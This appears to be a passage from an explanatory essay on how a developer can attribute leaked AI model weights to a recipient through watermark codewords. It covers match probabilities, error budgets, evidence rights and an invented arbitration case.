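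*Average Probability that a "Cold Hit" in a DNA Database Search Results* (Song, Patil and colleagues, 2008) considers a series of hypothetical cases in which a database match is the only evidence. A developer can likewise consider its own accusations as a series. If the odds are 10 to 1 that each accusation names the right copy, about nine in every 100 would name the wrong one.

Assuming that the true source always matches makes the developer's case look stronger than it is. If a leaker's changes damage the mark so badly that the source passes the threshold only 64% of the time, a lone match with Birch could also mean that Cedar's copy leaked but failed the test, and Birch matched by chance. At r = 0.9 and e = 0.0001, the odds that Birch is the source fall from 90 to 1 to about 14 to 1. Balding and Donnelly likewise find that missed true matches make it less useful to have eliminated everyone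 else.

A developer that stops at the first match also loses most of that benefit. If it finds Birch after 300 comparisons and doesn't test the other 700 recipients, the odds at r = 0.9 are about 12 to 1 instead of 90 to 1. The National Academies advise investigators who collect DNA from all potential suspects to test everyone, even after finding a match. The developer can do the same with almost no extra work.

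If two recipients match and only one copy leaked, neither can have more than a 50% chance of being the source unless other evidence separates them. Other evidence can also reduce the number of possible sources before any match. If only 100 recipients received the version that leaked, N is 100, and the odds are ten times as high.

### From the source copy to the person responsible

Knowing for certain which recipient's copy a leaked model came from does not establish who released it. Suppose, with invented figures, that when a leaked model derives from a recipient's copy, the recipient's own people released it in 50% of cases, thieves took it from the recipient or its suppliers in 40%, and it leaked from the developer's side in 10%. Even a perfect match between the leaked model and the recipient's copy would then give only a 50% chance that the recipient's own people leaked it.

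If a correct match leaves a 50% chance that the recipient leaked the weights, then odds of 10 to 1 that the match is right put the overall chance at about 45%. At 90 to 1 it is 49.5%, and at 450,000 to 1 it is almost 50%. A longer codeword or a stricter threshold can't raise it above 50%. Only evidence about how the weights were released can do that.

Suppose an examiner finds signs of a break-in after 60% of thefts, but after only 5% of other leaks, where the signs are unconnected to the leak. These figures are invented too. The probabilities change as follows:

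| Evidence | Birch's own people | Thief | Developer's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain match only | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Match and signs of a break-in at Birch | 9% | 89% | 2% |
| Match and no signs of a break-in | 65% | 22% | 13% |

A clean examination therefore counts against Birch but still leaves a 35% chance that someone else was responsible. It also slightly raises the chance that the developer lost the copy. A developer that examines only Birch's systems will miss this possibility.

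Nobody has published real shares for these routes, and they would vary between recipients. A judge can still ask how large the share for theft or for the developer would have to be to change the outcome. If a plausible figure would change it, the match can't support a finding that Birch leaked the model.

### Four verdicts and one error budget

The statistical part of an investigation can end without a clear answer. In the ZK-Trace scheme of Karim and colleagues, the tracer returns one of four verdicts. The examples below are for ten recipients and 512-bit codewords, where the threshold is about 101 points:

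| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Certified attribution | A recipient scores above the threshold and the certificate passes | A score of 150 |
| Certified tampering | A recipient scores below minus the threshold and the certificate for the inverted mark passes | A score of −180 |
| Uncertified lead | A score is beyond either threshold but its certificate fails | A score of 105 |
| No certified evidence | All scores lie between the two thresholds | A highest score of 40 |

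Strongly negative scores are suspicious because a leaker can push its own score far below zero by training its copy to show the opposite of each bit. If certificates pass at both ends of the score range, the tracer names the highest scorer as the leaker.

The developer can follow up an uncertified lead, for example by asking Birch to preserve its logs, but it shouldn't cancel Birch's licence on that basis. The fourth verdict doesn't clear anyone either. In one test by Karim and colleagues, all 20 simulated leakers avoided accusation by retraining their copies. Their scores lay between −6 and 73, too close to zero to support an accusation.

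The probability of error for both certified verdicts together is limited to 0.001, and any further kind of mark has to share that limit. Reading a second kind raises the threshold for the first from about 101 to 104 points. Repeated investigations also need one total limit. A developer that investigates 50 models and allows a 0.001 probability of error for each could have a 5% chance of making at least one certified accusation against an innocent recipient. To keep the total at 0.001, it has to allow 0.00002 for each model, which raises the threshold from 101 to about 119 points.

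The probability that a certified attribution is correct still depends on the prior. If the budget is 0.001 and the source always matches, the odds that the certified recipient's copy is the source are at least 1,000 to 1 when r is 50%, but could be as low as 10 to 1 when r is 1%.

### What a judge has to be able to recompute

A judge who simply accepts the developer's score is trusting the accuser. The developer should therefore hand over enough for an independent expert to check:

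- **The reading.** The expert extracts the bits from the leaked file using the procedure and coefficients that the developer registered before it issued any copies.
- **The codeword.** The expert confirms that Birch's codeword opens the seal the developer lodged at enrolment.
- **The scores.** The expert recalculates Birch's score and confirms that no other recipient passed the threshold.
- **The error rate.** The expert recalculates the threshold, and the certificate if there is one, from the number of recipients, the number of models tested and the number of times the developer read each of them.
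- **The odds.** The expert works out the odds for several priors, including one that favours Birch.

The expert would need 1,000 codewords to check all the scores, which conflicts with keeping the codebook secret. An outside custodian who already holds the codebook can check the scores instead and report them with recipients identified by number rather than name.

The expert can't check by recomputation whether the codebook stayed secret, so the judge also needs records of who opened it and when. The expert also can't tell from the leaked file alone how many other models the developer tested. If the developer sends every reading through the custodian, there is an independent count of those tests.

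### What an accused recipient should be able to demand

Birch needs most of the same material, along with some that only matters to its defence. It should have access to the leaked file, a record of where and when the developer found it, and the results of any earlier readings that failed to match. It should also see how unmarked models and other recipients' copies scored, since these results could show that the reader is biased towards Birch's codeword. Birch's own expert should be able to repeat the reading.

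The developer's records of its own conduct matter just as much. Birch should be able to see every run of the marking tool that used its codeword, any stored duplicates of its copy, and the delivery receipt. If the developer demands Birch's access logs, it has little reason to withhold its own records.

The developer and Birch each have a legitimate reason for secrecy. If the developer publishes its procedure for reading the marks, leakers can use it to remove them, and if Birch hands over its tuned weights, the developer may learn about Birch's private data. The licence can name a neutral examiner who receives both the procedure and the weights and reports only the result.

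Birch's defence should match the failure it suspects:

| Suspected failure | What Birch can argue | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance match | The developer tested more models or readings than it counted | The custodian's count and a recalculated threshold |
| Faulty reader | Unmarked or unrelated models also score high for Birch | Readings of those models |
| Framing by colluders | Somebody knew Birch's codeword, or the code is not frameproof | Codebook access records, and comparison with other recipients' copies |
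| Altered codebook | The developer assigned the codeword after the leak | A seal that does not open |
| Delivery mix-up | Birch received another recipient's copy | The signed receipt and the mark in Birch's original file |
| Developer's duplicate | The developer made or kept another copy | Marking-tool records, and differences between the leaked model and Birch's file |
| Theft | Birch's copy leaked, but Birch did not release it | Forensic examination of Birch and its suppliers |

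If Birch argues that a thief took the file, it accepts that the match is correct, which can make it liable under a licence that holds it responsible for security. Birch may therefore want to argue first that the match is false and, failing that, that a thief took the file. A judge shouldn't treat the second argument as an admission, because Birch may not know which is true until it has seen the developer's records.

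Some defences give little reason to doubt an accusation. In ZK-Trace, Birch could not clear itself by proving that it holds a valid credential, since a guilty station would hold one too. The argument that colluders could have framed Birch is also weak if the codewords were random and secret, since colluders who didn't know Birch's codeword could match it only by luck.

### A dispute from leak to verdict

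In this invented case, a developer has issued 1,000 copies of a model with random 128-bit codewords and set its threshold at 95 matching bits, which allows for testing 50 suspect models. On 2 May a model appears on a public site, and it is the twelfth the developer has tested. The codeword of one recipient, Birch, matches the bits read from the model in 108 positions. The next best recipient's codeword matches in 82, which is about the highest match expected by chance among 999 innocent recipients. The developer accuses Birch of leaking the model, and the case goes to an arbitrator.

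An independent expert repeats the reading and gets the same bits. Birch's seal opens, and the custodian confirms the count of twelve models. The per-recipient rate is below one in 50 million. Birch's lawyer says most models on the site are unrelated to the developer, so the arbitrator uses a prior of only 1%. The odds are still about 500 to 1 that the model derives from a copy with Birch's codeword.

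Birch then argues that colluders framed it. The custodian's records show that nobody had opened Birch's codebook entry since enrolment, and the arbitrator rejects the argument for lack of evidence.

Birch's next request produces the marking tool's log, which shows two runs with Birch's codeword. The developer can't explain the second run, in January. The developer may therefore have held another copy with the same codeword, and the arbitrator needs evidence that distinguishes that copy from Birch's.

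Birch had tuned its copy on its own data in February. The neutral examiner compares the changes in the leaked model with those in Birch's February version and finds a correlation of 0.6. Versions that other companies tuned independently reach at most 0.02. Birch never gave the February version to the developer, so the arbitrator rules out the January duplicate as the source. With the invented shares from before, removing the developer's 10% leaves a 56% chance that Birch's own people released the model and a 44% chance that a thief did.

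Three places held the February version at full precision: Birch's server, its backup firm and a contractor. The backup firm's records show that on 9 April an unfamiliar account listed folders, searched for passwords and then copied 140 GB to a rented machine abroad. The arbitrator judges that this activity is about 100 times more probable if a thief released the model than if Birch's staff did, which raises the odds of theft to about 80 to 1.

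The arbitrator finds that the leaked model came from Birch's copy but that the developer has not shown that Birch released it, so the claim for disclosing the weights fails. However, the licence required Birch to encrypt its backups, and the thief could read the files only because they were unencrypted. Birch pays the capped damages for that breach and keeps its licence. The developer has to withdraw its accusation that Birch leaked the model and account for the January run.
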